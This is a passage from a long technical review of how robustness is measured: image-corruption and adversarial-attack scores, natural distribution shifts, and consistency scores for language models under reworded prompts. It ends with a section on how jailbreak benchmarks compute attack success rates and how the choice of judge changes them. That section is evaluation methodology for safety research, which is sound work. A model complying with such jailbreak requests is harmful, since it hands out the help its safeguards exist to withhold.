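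The metric also gives all 15 corruptions equal weight, although Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as a model's expected accuracy when corruptions occur about as often as they do in the real world. The four blurs therefore make up 27% of the score, even for a user whose camera never moves. If 80% of a user's damaged photos were noisy and 20% had the wrong brightness, model A would get 70% of them wrong and model B 62.4%. With the proportions reversed, A would get 40% wrong and B 45.6%. Users who know roughly what goes wrong with their own photos can redo this calculation if the evaluator has published the error for each corruption.

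A low mCE can also simply reflect a model that is good at ordinary photos. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a second metric, relative mCE, which subtracts each model's error on clean photos before dividing:

relative CE(f, c) = Σₛ [E(f, s, c) − E(f, clean)] / Σₛ [E(AlexNet, s, c) − E(AlexNet, clean)]

ResNet-50, a much more accurate network than AlexNet, had an mCE of 76.7 but a relative mCE of 105.0. JPEG compression, for example, raised AlexNet's error by about 17 percentage points, from 43.5% to 60.7%. It raised ResNet-50's by about 23 points, from 23.9% to about 47%, though ResNet-50 still made fewer mistakes. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet.

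Corruption scores don't simply track accuracy on clean photos. DenseNet-121 made slightly more errors than ResNet-50 on clean photos (25.6% against 23.9%) but had a lower mean corruption error (mCE), at 73.4.

### Accuracy under small, bounded attacks

ImageNet-C measures average performance on damage that has nothing to do with the model. An adversarial test measures the worst case: someone who is trying to fool this particular model changes the photo, but only slightly. If x is a photo, y its label and δ the change to its pixels, the score is

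adversarial accuracy = share of photos for which f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The bound ε corresponds to severity in ImageNet-C. Its meaning depends on how the size of a change is measured. The most common rule, ℓ∞, allows each colour value in each pixel to change by at most ε. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, gives the standard setting for CIFAR-10 as ε = 8/255, or eight steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Another rule, ℓ2, limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

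Evaluators can't try every permitted change, so they search for one that makes the model misclassify the photo. The usual method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly makes the tiny pixel changes estimated to increase the model's error most, and brings the photo back within the bound if they take it outside. If the search fails, the photo counts as correctly classified. A better search might have succeeded, so the reported accuracy is an upper limit on the true accuracy.

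Two more invented models show what these choices do.

| Model | No attack | Weak attack, ε = 2/255 | Strong attack, ε = 2/255 | Strong attack, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 90% | 65% | 50% | 10% |
| Model D | 80% | 60% | 58% | 35% |

An evaluator would recommend model C after using the weak attack but model D after using the strong one. This happens with real defences. Talluri reports that Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models with a stronger set of attacks in 2020. Accuracy was lower in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

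A bound can also be so loose that nearly every model fails, which shows that the models are vulnerable but means their scores can't be used to rank them. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) tested models that label every pixel of an image, and almost all of them failed completely, with scores near zero, at ε = 8/255 under the ℓ∞ rule.

An average over several attacks also hides the worst case, in which the attacker uses whichever attack works on each image. In Talluri's tests of leading CIFAR-10 models, average robustness across several kinds of change was 23.5 points higher than worst-case robustness.

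Training against attacks sometimes helps with harmless disturbances. Hendrycks and Dietterich also built ImageNet-P, a set of short sequences in which a photo changes slightly from frame to frame, and counted how often a model's answer changed. On a smaller version of ImageNet-P, adversarial logit pairing, a training method designed to defend against attacks, cut these changes by 41%, although other researchers had already shown how attacks could get past it.

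### The 2020 test on natural shifts

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested whether robustness to artificial changes carries over to unaltered photos. The study evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The models included 78 ordinary ones, 86 designed to be robust, and 30 trained on much more data than ImageNet. The artificial conditions included the ImageNet-C corruptions and adversarial attacks that could change each image only by a limited amount. The natural conditions included ImageNetV2 (a rebuilt ImageNet test set), ObjectNet (household objects in unusual positions and places), and frames from two video collections.

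Taori and colleagues first had to separate robustness from accuracy. In their example, one model's accuracy falls from 80% on standard photos to 75% on shifted ones, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is still one point more accurate on the shifted photos, but it lost 14 points while the first lost five.

The size of the drop isn't a fair measure either, because the expected drop depends on how accurate a model was to begin with. So they used accuracy on the line, the trend that ordinary models follow, as a baseline. Let acc₁ be a model's accuracy on standard photos, acc₂ its accuracy on shifted photos, and β(x) the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for an ordinary model with standard accuracy x. Effective robustness is the distance above the line:

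ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

The line that Recht and colleagues fitted for ImageNetV2 can serve as β in the example. It predicts 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6% for the first model and 79.7% for the second. The first therefore has an effective robustness of +6.4 points, and the second −3.7. (Taori and colleagues fitted their own lines on stretched axes, so their values would differ a little.)

A model can have high effective robustness and still be a bad choice, since a training method might lower both accuracies and leave the model above the line. To catch this, Taori and colleagues also defined relative robustness, which compares a model f′ that has had some robustness treatment with the same model f without it:

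τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

A useful treatment has to make both numbers positive.

Adversarial training failed this test on one of the video collections, ImageNet-Vid-Robust. The standard score there was accuracy on a single frame. The shifted score counted a video as correct only if the model was also right on up to 20 similar frames nearby. Adversarially trained models of all kinds had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points. For versions of ResNet-50, where a direct comparison with the untreated network is possible, the average was +4.3, but relative robustness averaged −8.5. If the untreated network lay on the line, the two measures are connected by

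τ(f′) = ρ(f′) − [β(acc₁(f)) − β(acc₁(f′))]

so the loss of ordinary accuracy must have cost about 13 points, three times what the treatment gained. These models were steadier from frame to frame and still less often right. Someone who needs correct answers should use the untreated network.

### Correlations with natural shifts

Taori and colleagues compared each model's robustness to artificial changes with its effective robustness on natural shifts. Their main result concerns models that had received a robustness treatment or extra training data.

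| Natural shift | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.52 | 0.36 |

On the first two datasets, a model's robustness to corruptions, given its accuracy, barely predicted its effective robustness. It was a better predictor on the video frames, probably because these are often blurred or compressed, which is the kind of damage ImageNet-C imitates. Training a ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed photos gave it an effective robustness of 5.4 points and a relative robustness of 6.3 on YTBB-Robust, but did not help consistently on the other natural shifts.

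The low correlation for ImageNetV2 is hard to interpret because models showed little effective robustness on that dataset. Among the more accurate models, the best that Taori and colleagues highlight was only 2.1 points above the line. Much of the variation between models may be due to chance in which photos were chosen for the test set, and chance lowers correlations. ImageNetV2 was also built to resemble the original test set, so there is little reason to expect its photos to be noisier or blurrier. The result is strong evidence against using ImageNet-C as a general measure of robustness, but it doesn't rule out that resistance to blur helps when photos are blurred.

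Training on artificially altered images did help on one other dataset, ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. A model trained with two methods that distort its training photos had an effective robustness of 11.2 points. One adversarially trained model reached 22.7 points and, unlike the versions of ResNet-50 on video, also beat its counterpart without adversarial training, by 5.7 points.

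Accuracy under changed brightness and Gaussian blur was among the better predictors of natural robustness on the newly collected datasets, but models trained on brighter or blurrier photos had no substantial effective robustness on those datasets. A score can therefore be a decent predictor until developers start to train for it. Training on one corruption also usually did not help with the others.

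Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and it did not help reliably. A model trained on 300 million Google images did slightly worse on ImageNetV2 than an ordinary model of the same accuracy, with an effective robustness of −0.23 points. Taori and colleagues recommend that researchers control for accuracy and test on natural shifts as well. They would keep the artificial tests, because attacks are a security problem whether or not the test results predict anything else.

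### Choosing better corruptions

Perhaps ImageNet-C contains the wrong mixture of corruptions. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) looked for corruptions that test the same thing. They trained one network on each of 40 corruptions and measured how much this helped with the others. They counted two corruptions as overlapping if training on either one protected a network against the other. They then sorted the corruptions by overlap into six groups, such as blurs, lighting changes and colour distortions. As a check, they measured how much accuracy 21 other models lost under each corruption. These losses had an average correlation of 0.67 for two corruptions from the same group and 0.10 for two from different groups.

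They then randomly assembled thousands of small benchmarks and compared the losses on each with those on five natural datasets. For benchmarks of six corruptions, the average correlation was 0.668 when the corruptions came from two groups and 0.716 when they came from all six. Taking three corruptions from each group raised it to 0.748. In benchmarks of 12 corruptions, drawing unequal numbers from the groups lowered the average correlation from 0.740 to 0.680 in the most uneven case. ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P had correlations of 0.702 and 0.650.

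So the choice of corruptions matters, though the gain over ImageNet-C is modest for a sample of 21 models. The gain also reverses on ImageNetV2, where the new benchmarks had a correlation of 0.785, compared with 0.857 and 0.920 for the two older ones. Laugros and colleagues leave the reason for this reversal open.

Those last figures seem to contradict the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found for the same dataset. Most of the conflict probably comes from the choice of metric. Laugros and colleagues measured the plain drop in accuracy, and accurate models tend to lose less on every test. Three invented models that lie exactly on the ImageNetV2 line illustrate this.

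| Standard accuracy | Drop on ImageNetV2 | Drop on corrupted photos | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 13.6 points | 40 points | 0 |
| 70% | 12.5 points | 35 points | 0 |
| 80% | 11.4 points | 30 points | 0 |

The two drops have a correlation of exactly 1, yet no model is more robust than its accuracy predicts. Laugros and colleagues say that drops are comparable only between models of similar standard accuracy, and that their models meet this condition. But their models include ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, whose standard accuracies differ by more than six percentage points in Hendrycks and Dietterich's results. Laugros and colleagues' finding about groups of corruptions is more reliable than the correlations, because they calculated every correlation on the same models.

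The appropriate metric depends on the claim. Someone choosing between finished models can use plain accuracy on shifted photos, because it doesn't matter to them why one model is better. A researcher who claims that a training method makes models robust needs effective robustness to rule out that the method only made them more accurate in general.

### How many kinds of robustness the metrics measure

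If corruptions and natural shifts test quite separate abilities, robustness metrics should vary in many independent ways. In *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020) tested this on 39 models and 23 metrics, including scores on ImageNet-C, ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and video frames. For each metric, they predicted the models' scores from ImageNet accuracy alone and kept the part of each score that accuracy didn't explain. They searched these remainders for shared patterns using principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which a set of numbers varies most. To see how strong a pattern chance would produce, they shuffled the models' scores and repeated the analysis.

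Only one pattern was clearly stronger than chance, so the 23 metrics measured roughly two things, ImageNet accuracy and one other. This gives some support to the idea that a common robustness shows up on many tests. It also suggests that reporting ten robustness scores instead of two may add little.

Djolonga and colleagues also found that the amount of training is a plausible candidate for the common factor. When they trained a large network on 13 million images instead of one million, and for ten times as long, its errors fell by 20 to 30% on most of the shifted datasets. Their 39 models came from 12 families, several of which had used extra data, so a single factor may stand out more in this collection than it would among models trained on the same photos. 39 models are also too few to detect a weaker second pattern. The metrics most useful for distinguishing the families came from new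 photos and videos, not from altered versions of ImageNet, which fits the advice to include at least one natural shift.

### Artificial and real weather in driving scenes

The most favourable evidence for artificial corruptions comes from semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of an image as road, car, pedestrian and so on. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* reports that corruptions are a usable substitute for real bad weather. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) give the details in a companion paper, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They took models trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes in normal weather, and tested them on Cityscapes photos with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at the middle severity, and on ACDC, a collection of similar scenes photographed at night and in real fog, rain and snow.

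The metric was mean intersection over union, which is the area where the model's region and the true region overlap, divided by the area they cover together, averaged over object types. Models' average scores over all 15 corruptions had a correlation of 0.759 with their scores on ACDC. The results for single corruptions were much less consistent.

| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
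|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial snow was a good guide to real snow even though the two look different. Artificial frost was a better guide to real fog than artificial fog was. Changing the brightness of a daytime photo doesn't add headlights or glare. How realistic a corruption looks is therefore a poor basis for choosing it, and a developer would need real photos to find out which corruptions work.

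The figures in *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* don't support its conclusion that researchers no longer need to photograph bad weather. A correlation of 0.759 means that the corruption scores account for about 58% of the variation between models, which is enough for a first selection but not for deciding whether a car can drive at night. The scores also aren't corrected for how well each model does in good weather, so some of the correlation must come from some models being better at segmentation in general. A stricter test would be whether the corruption scores predict performance on ACDC better than ordinary Cityscapes scores do.

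Corruption scores might still carry over better here than in Taori and colleagues' study, because Cityscapes and ACDC show similar streets and differ mainly in weather and light, which several of the corruptions imitate. ImageNet and ObjectNet differ in the objects' positions and surroundings, which noise and fog don't reproduce. An evaluator can often make this comparison before running any test, by listing what will change in use and checking which corruptions imitate those changes.

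How well results transfer between artificial tests also varies by task. In segmentation, models that withstood ℓ2 attacks also tended to do somewhat better on corruptions. In object detection, where models draw boxes around objects, *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* found no such relation. A developer who has tested a detector only against attacks can't assume it will work well on blurred images.

### Models trained on web images

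ImageNet-C tested models on unfamiliar damage because the models of its time had seen mostly clean photos. Models trained on billions of web images have already seen many examples of blur and JPEG compression. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer out-of-distribution for such models, and that scores on the older benchmarks are approaching their ceiling. A high score may mean that a model can handle new kinds of damage, or only that it saw these kinds in training. The researchers designed six distortions meant to be unfamiliar even to web-trained models and tested people on the same images in a laboratory. The best models matched or beat the best human observers, whereas in 2019 Hendrycks and Dietterich had called classifiers "decidedly subhuman" on corrupted photos.

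The same doubt applies to vision-language models that answer questions about images. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) found these models fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because their training data contain such corruptions, so it focused on those that still cause trouble, such as noise, some blurs and snow. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but an average over corruptions chosen for being hard is not comparable with an average over all corruptions.

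Ordinary accuracy may also be a weaker guide to robustness for these models. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated on MMRobustBench, a benchmark that applies 14 corruptions to seven sets of tasks.

Accuracy under corruption can also mislead because newly correct answers can hide newly wrong ones. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 models on multiple-choice questions with 19 corruptions and found that mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and a slight blur turns five right answers wrong and eight wrong answers right. Accuracy rises to 63%, even though 13 answers have changed and the model now gets one in twelve of the questions it had answered correctly wrong. Sui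 and colleagues therefore track the questions a model originally got right separately from those it got wrong. They also score how the model's confidence is spread over the options, since its answer can stay the same while its confidence in that answer falls sharply.

Another gap is that existing tests, including the broad set of distortions in *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), mainly strain a model's perception, as *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) points out. That paper adds distracting content that is perfectly visible but can mislead the model's reasoning, a problem that clearer images would not fix.

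The correlations from 2020 describe classifiers that had mostly been trained on ImageNet, and they may not hold for today's models. Repeating the calculation is difficult because measuring effective robustness requires a line fitted to ordinary models and a standard test set that resembles their training data, and ImageNet may not resemble the training data of a model trained on the web. The segmentation results are more recent, but they concern models trained on one collection of street scenes.

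Measuring the shift directly is a safer basis for a claim about a particular setting. A company that wants to say its cars recognise pedestrians in fog can use artificial corruptions to discard weak models with little effort. It then needs to test the remaining models on labelled photos taken in real fog and on the same roads in clear weather, to find out how much fog lowers their accuracy and whether they are still accurate enough.

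## Custom robustness scores for language models when inputs are reworded

Rewording a question or reformatting a table tests a language model's robustness much as blurring a photo tests an image classifier's. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning, and in which one model, Llama-2-70B-chat, lost 45 points between its best and worst prompts. Research on image corruptions has a standard metric, mCE, but papers on rewording tend to define their own. These scores can rank the same two models in opposite orders, and several can be high for a model that is always wrong.

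### The formulas, and a case where they disagree

Suppose a model answers N questions, each in V wordings, and sᵢᵥ is its score on question i in wording v, from 0 to 1. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *The Mighty ToRR*, introduced ToRR, a benchmark of tasks about tables. Its robustness score is 1 minus the average gap between a question's best and worst result:

range score = 1 − (1/N) Σᵢ (maxᵥ sᵢᵥ − minᵥ sᵢᵥ)

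Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, report the same worst-case score as in the clinic example, which here is the share of questions that a model gets right in every wording. They add a best case, the share it gets right in at least one:

best case = (1/N) Σᵢ maxᵥ sᵢᵥ

When answers are scored only as right or wrong, ToRR's score equals 1 − (best case − worst case), so the two papers partly measure the same thing under different names.

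Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, mainly use the share of unchanged answers, which ignores whether the answers are right. They also report a relative drop:

unchanged answers = (questions with the same answer in all V versions) / N

relative drop = 1 − (score on the changed version) / (score on the original)

(Their appendix prints the last fraction upside down, which contradicts their description of it.) Other papers use the standard deviation of a question's scores. *RoParQ* (2025), for example, computes it over three paraphrases. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) lists several more measures.

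In an invented example, model A scores 0.90, 0.90 and 0.60 on three wordings of the same test, and model B scores 0.75, 0.75 and 0.70.

| Score | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.73 | A |
| Worst wording | 0.60 | 0.70 | B |
| 1 − range | 0.70 | 0.95 | B |
| Average relative drop from the first wording | 17% | 3% | B |

Model A is better for a company that can choose the wording itself, because the company can avoid the third wording. Model A is also better if customers use all three wordings equally often and only the total number of errors matters. A company that has promised 70% accuracy whichever wording its customers use needs model B.

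The table uses each model's score on the whole test, whereas ToRR calculates the range for each question and then averages the ranges, which can change the result. If the test has 100 questions, model B gets 25, 25 and 30 of them wrong in the three wordings. If 25 questions are wrong in every wording and five more are wrong only in the third, the range score is 0.95. If no question is wrong twice, 80 questions have a mixture of right and wrong answers, and the range score is 0.20. Model A's score can lie anywhere from 0.40 to 0.70. The six numbers are therefore not enough to determine which model is steadier on individual questions or what share of answers stayed unchanged.

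### Steady averages and unsteady answers

This gap between averages and individual questions is large in practice. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on two benchmarks of factual questions and two of mathematics. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and automatic checks removed those that stayed too close to the original or changed its meaning. Rewording usually changed average accuracy by less than about five points. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-4.1 scored 94.0% on the original wording and 89.7% on average over all wordings, yet it answered 15% of the questions correctly in some wordings and incorrectly in others. Four other models with original scores of 94 to 95% did the same on 16 to 17%.

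Average scores hide this because gains and losses cancel out, as with corrupted images. On the TruthfulQA benchmark, the small model Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% both on the original questions and by majority vote over all wordings, but the two scoring methods gave different verdicts on 23% of questions.

A verdict can change without a right answer being lost, because the verdict on a factual question could also be "not attempted". Qwen-3 1.7B correctly answered only about 1% of the questions in another benchmark, SimpleQA, but had mixed verdicts on 47% of them. Most of these were presumably switches between a wrong answer and no answer.

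Faulty paraphrases, which change what a question asks, can also inflate a worst-case measure. People who checked about 1,250 pairs agreed that both versions asked the same thing in 92 to 98% of them, depending on the dataset. If 2% of paraphrases are faulty and each question has five, about 10% of questions have at least one faulty paraphrase. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks did not change their conclusions, so faulty paraphrases are unlikely to explain the whole effect. The percentages may still be somewhat high.

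The scoring rule can itself make scores unstable. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and found that much of their apparent sensitivity to wording came from rigid scoring, such as rejecting a synonym of the right answer. When it used another language model as the judge, scores varied much less between templates and model rankings agreed more closely. Faghih and colleagues partly avoid this problem by treating equivalent numbers, such as 0.25 and 1/4, as the same answer.

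Scores also depend on how many versions the evaluator tries. ToRR presents each table in seven text formats, such as JSON and HTML, once as it is and once with each of four rearrangements, such as shuffled rows, for a total of 35 versions. A model that got each version right 90% of the time, independently, would have mixed results on 27% of questions with three versions and on 97% with 35. Its range score would fall from 0.73 to 0.03 without any change in the model. Real errors aren't independent, but more versions still lower the score. The best range score on ToRR, 0.70 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is therefore not comparable with a 0.70 from three wordings.

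Testing many versions still makes model rankings more reliable. On ToRR, no table format was consistently best, and rankings of the 14 models agreed poorly when each was based on a different single version. On FinQA, a dataset of questions about financial reports, agreement between rankings rose from 0.35 to 0.93 (where 1 means identical rankings) when each ranking used 11 versions instead of one. Fifty questions in two versions each gave about as reliable a ranking as 100 questions in one version, which is useful when more labelled questions are hard to get.

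### Robustness as a by-product of accuracy

*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* argues that separate robustness scores may soon matter less, because models become consistent once they master a task. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested nine open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V2.5, on 100 questions from each of six datasets. The easiest was IMDB, where a model decides whether a film review is positive, and the hardest was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. BoolQ (yes/no reading questions), MMLU, MMLU-Pro and RewardBench were in between.

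Each question came in 24 versions, which combined two prompt wordings, two or four worked examples, three noise conditions (none, altered spaces, or random characters at both ends) and two settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. This gave about 130,000 answers.

A model's accuracy on a dataset explained 92.4% of the variation in its consistency, the share of its answers that stayed the same when inputs were reworded. Each extra point of accuracy was associated with 1.05 extra points of consistency. On IMDB, accuracy was 95 to 97%, and models gave the same answer in all 24 versions for 81 to 94% of reviews. The standard deviation and the relative drop followed the same trend. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness, and that models are ready for use on older tasks they have mastered.

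One possible objection is that high scores leave little room for variation. This is partly true. At 97% accuracy over 24 versions, a question has 0.72 wrong answers on average, so at most 72% of questions can contain one. In general,

unchanged answers ≥ 1 − 24 × (1 − accuracy)

The minimum consistency is 28% at 97% accuracy and 97.6% at 99.9%. Near-perfect accuracy therefore guarantees high consistency, but the IMDB results are far above the minimum. Accuracy limits the standard deviation more tightly. For right-or-wrong answers with average accuracy p, the standard deviation averaged over questions can't exceed √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.50 at 50% accuracy and 0.17 at 97%. The limit is also 0.17 at 3%, so a model that nearly always fails looks as stable as one that nearly always succeeds.

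Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare their results with a random baseline, the consistency a model would have if every answer had the same independent chance of being right. On IMDB the baseline is only 33 to 54%. Consistency above the baseline shows that errors cluster on certain questions. Such clustering is expected on any test whose questions differ in difficulty, so it is weak evidence that mastery itself makes a model more stable.

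Models with similar accuracy can also differ in ways that matter to a buyer. On BoolQ, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy, but gpt-oss-120b's answers stayed the same on 78% of questions and gpt-oss-20b's on 56%.

The changes were also mild. The study used only one alternative wording of the prompt for each dataset, whereas Faghih and colleagues reworded every question. The results are still similar. On GSM8K, the models that scored about 94% on the original wording had uniform verdicts on 83 to 85% of questions, which is within the IMDB range. The two groups mainly disagree about whether that is good enough. It may be for a film-review classifier, but not for a tax office, where one taxpayer in seven would get different answers depending on how they phrased the question. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not extend to closed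 models, strong attacks, tool use or other kinds of task.

### The repeat on ToRR

To check that the result didn't depend on their metric, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues analyzed ToRR's published results, which use the range score and mostly involve written answers. They report a correlation of 0.91 between performance and robustness. All five researchers also co-wrote ToRR, although they call it an independent collection and other researchers built its ten source datasets.

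The correlation between the 14 models' overall performance and robustness in ToRR's main results is also 0.91. If this is the comparison behind the reported figure, it shows that better models are more robust on average. It doesn't test the stronger claim that the task matters more than the model, because each model's scores are averaged over all the tasks.

The results for individual datasets are less uniform. Across the same 14 models, the correlation is 0.98 on WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables, and −0.11 on FinQA.

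| Dataset | Model | Performance | Range score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiTableQuestions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| WikiTableQuestions | Mixtral 8x7B | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| FinQA | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| FinQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.63 |

Llama 3.1 8B is the worst model on FinQA but has the highest robustness score, because its scores on a question it fails in all 35 versions have a range of zero. Without this model, the correlation is 0.61. In the 2026 study's own experiments, the plots of standard deviations account for this problem by separating constant success from constant failure, but ToRR's score does not separate them.

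Agreement between several metrics shows that a finding doesn't come from a quirk of one formula. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks when the metrics are calculated from the same answers, because the range, the standard deviation and the share of unchanged answers all indicate perfect stability if the answers never change. Metrics can also agree because each of them tracks accuracy, as accuracy drops on different image datasets did in the previous section. Agreement also doesn't show that replacing spaces with tabs or shuffling table rows resembles how real users change prompts.

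### Two metrics with broad claims

Two works from 2026 propose more ambitious metrics. Ghosh Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, ask how far one can change the description of a programming task before a model writes a program that behaves differently. Their method replaces words with close neighbours according to GloVe, a system that places words used in similar contexts near each other. It sorts the new descriptions by their distance from the original and tries them in order until the model fails. For a task t, the result is

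distance to failure(t) = min {distance(x, t) : the model fails on description x}

and the robustness score is the average over all tasks. A second score uses the last description before the failure, because text, unlike an image, can't change by arbitrarily small steps.

One strength of this approach is that it runs the programs on automatically generated tests, so a failure is a difference in actual behaviour. Another is that the search needs fewer than 17 queries per task on average. On 900 Java tasks, models typically failed after two or three word replacements, and after fewer on more complex tasks.

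However, some replacements change the task. In the paper's example, "read" is the second-closest neighbour of "write". If an instruction to write a file becomes one to read it, a model that correctly follows the new instruction would count as failing. Ghosh Paul and colleagues deliberately allow ill-fitting words because users make such mistakes, but the score can't distinguish a fragile model from one that correctly follows a changed instruction. Since a failure means departing from the model's own first program, a model that keeps producing the same wrong program also looks robust.

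The results also depend on how the distance between texts is measured. Ghosh Paul and colleagues tried ten measures of text similarity. One based on the language model RoBERTa separated Gemini Pro from Codex, Llama 2 and Falcon, while two others couldn't separate any of the models. They write in their abstract that the method ranks the four "with confidence from best to worst", but even with RoBERTa the differences between Codex and Llama 2, and between Llama 2 and Falcon, were not statistically significant.

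All the tasks were in Java and came from ScenEval, a benchmark the same three researchers had built. They acknowledge that the scores may not carry over to other languages and recommend further experiments, but they are still confident that their conclusions about the method's effectiveness and efficiency "should be generalisable to all programming languages and all scenarios". The search procedure can certainly run on Python tasks, but it would take experiments to find out whether it distinguishes between models there, or between current models, which are far stronger than the four they tested.

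Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a PhD thesis, measures changes before they reach the final answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible next token a probability. Maloyan's metric compares these probabilities, pₜ, for a prompt x and a slightly changed prompt x′ at each of the T steps of one fixed answer:

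D_T(x, x′) = (1/T) Σₜ D(pₜ(x), pₜ(x′))

R_stab = average over x of [1 − max D_T(x, x′)]

The maximum covers all small changes to x. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. In principle, R_stab could show that a model was close to changing its answer even when it didn't.

The thesis rates R_stab and other metrics on invariance, sensitivity and ease of computation, and gives R_stab "high" for the first two. Maloyan states that these ratings are "qualitative assessments" and "not measured values". The metrics from outside the thesis are easy to outperform, since they measure overlap with a reference text and how predictable a text is. The comparison omits worst-case accuracy, the obvious alternative to R_stab.

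Maloyan ran one small experiment with GPT-4o-mini, using 20 prompts and five harmless changes to each, such as different punctuation. The average R_stab was 0.115, and 5% of the outputs stayed identical word for word. The experiment was meant to check that R_stab is no lower than a stricter metric from the same thesis, and the result is consistent with this. Maloyan notes that the sample is too small for a firm conclusion, that the calculation used only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, and that the model wrote each answer freely instead of following a fixed one. The free writing makes the average R_stab hard to interpret, because a step-by-step comparison finds large differences between two correct answers if one begins "Paris is the capital" and the other "The capital is Paris".

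Ghosh Paul and colleagues therefore have the better-tested metric, but their claim extends well beyond the one language and four old models they tested. Maloyan's mathematics applies to any model that exposes its probabilities, but Maloyan has not yet shown that a low score means worse answers.

### Evidence a new score needs

Before other people use a new robustness score, its authors should calculate it alongside existing scores on the same answers. They should at least compare it with worst-case accuracy, which is simple and gives no credit to a model that gets a question wrong in every wording. The comparison should include models of similar accuracy, since otherwise the scores may agree merely because both track accuracy. Where the scores disagree, the authors should look at individual questions and explain which score is right. A new score that always agrees with worst-case accuracy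 is useful only if it takes less computation.

A custom score also needs evidence that it responds to real failures and little else. One way to test this is to collect pairs of answers that people have labelled as equivalent or meaningfully different. A good score should fall for the different pairs and stay the same for the equivalent ones. For R_stab, this would mean checking whether prompts with low scores are the ones where rewording produces wrong answers. For the distance to failure, someone would have to read a sample of the reworded tasks and remove those that require a different program.

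Finally, a score should be tested on data its designers did not build, with models they did not use while designing it. Ghosh Paul and colleagues could run their method on another group's Python tasks, with the similarity measure chosen in advance. Faghih and colleagues come closer to meeting this requirement because their questions come from four established benchmarks, but they produced all the paraphrases themselves. Different wordings of the same request, collected from real users, would be a harder test and more informative for a company whose customers write their own prompts.

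## Attack success rates in jailbreak benchmarks

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. Jailbreak benchmarks report an attack success rate, the share of an attacker's goals that a judge counts as achieved. The judge can be a person, a rule or another model. Developers cite low rates as evidence that a model is safe, and researchers cite high rates as evidence that a new attack is better than older ones.

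An attack's measured success rate depends heavily on the judge, because harmful requests, unlike maths problems, have no answer key. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three models. One attack had the highest success rate of the eight (96.0%) when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, and the lowest (2.7%) when the judge was a language model with detailed scoring instructions. The researchers reviewed 50 of the responses and found that 31 merely restated the request in English.

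### What the rate counts

An attack success rate depends on the set of harmful requests, the test conditions, the number of attempts, the judge and the aggregation. A common version gives the attacker up to K attempts at each of n requests:

attack success rate = (requests with at least one response that the judge counts as a success) / n

When the attack success rate is the share of requests that get at least one harmful response, a model that gives harmful help in one of 100 responses to every request scores 100%. If the tester counted the share of responses instead, the same model would score 1%.

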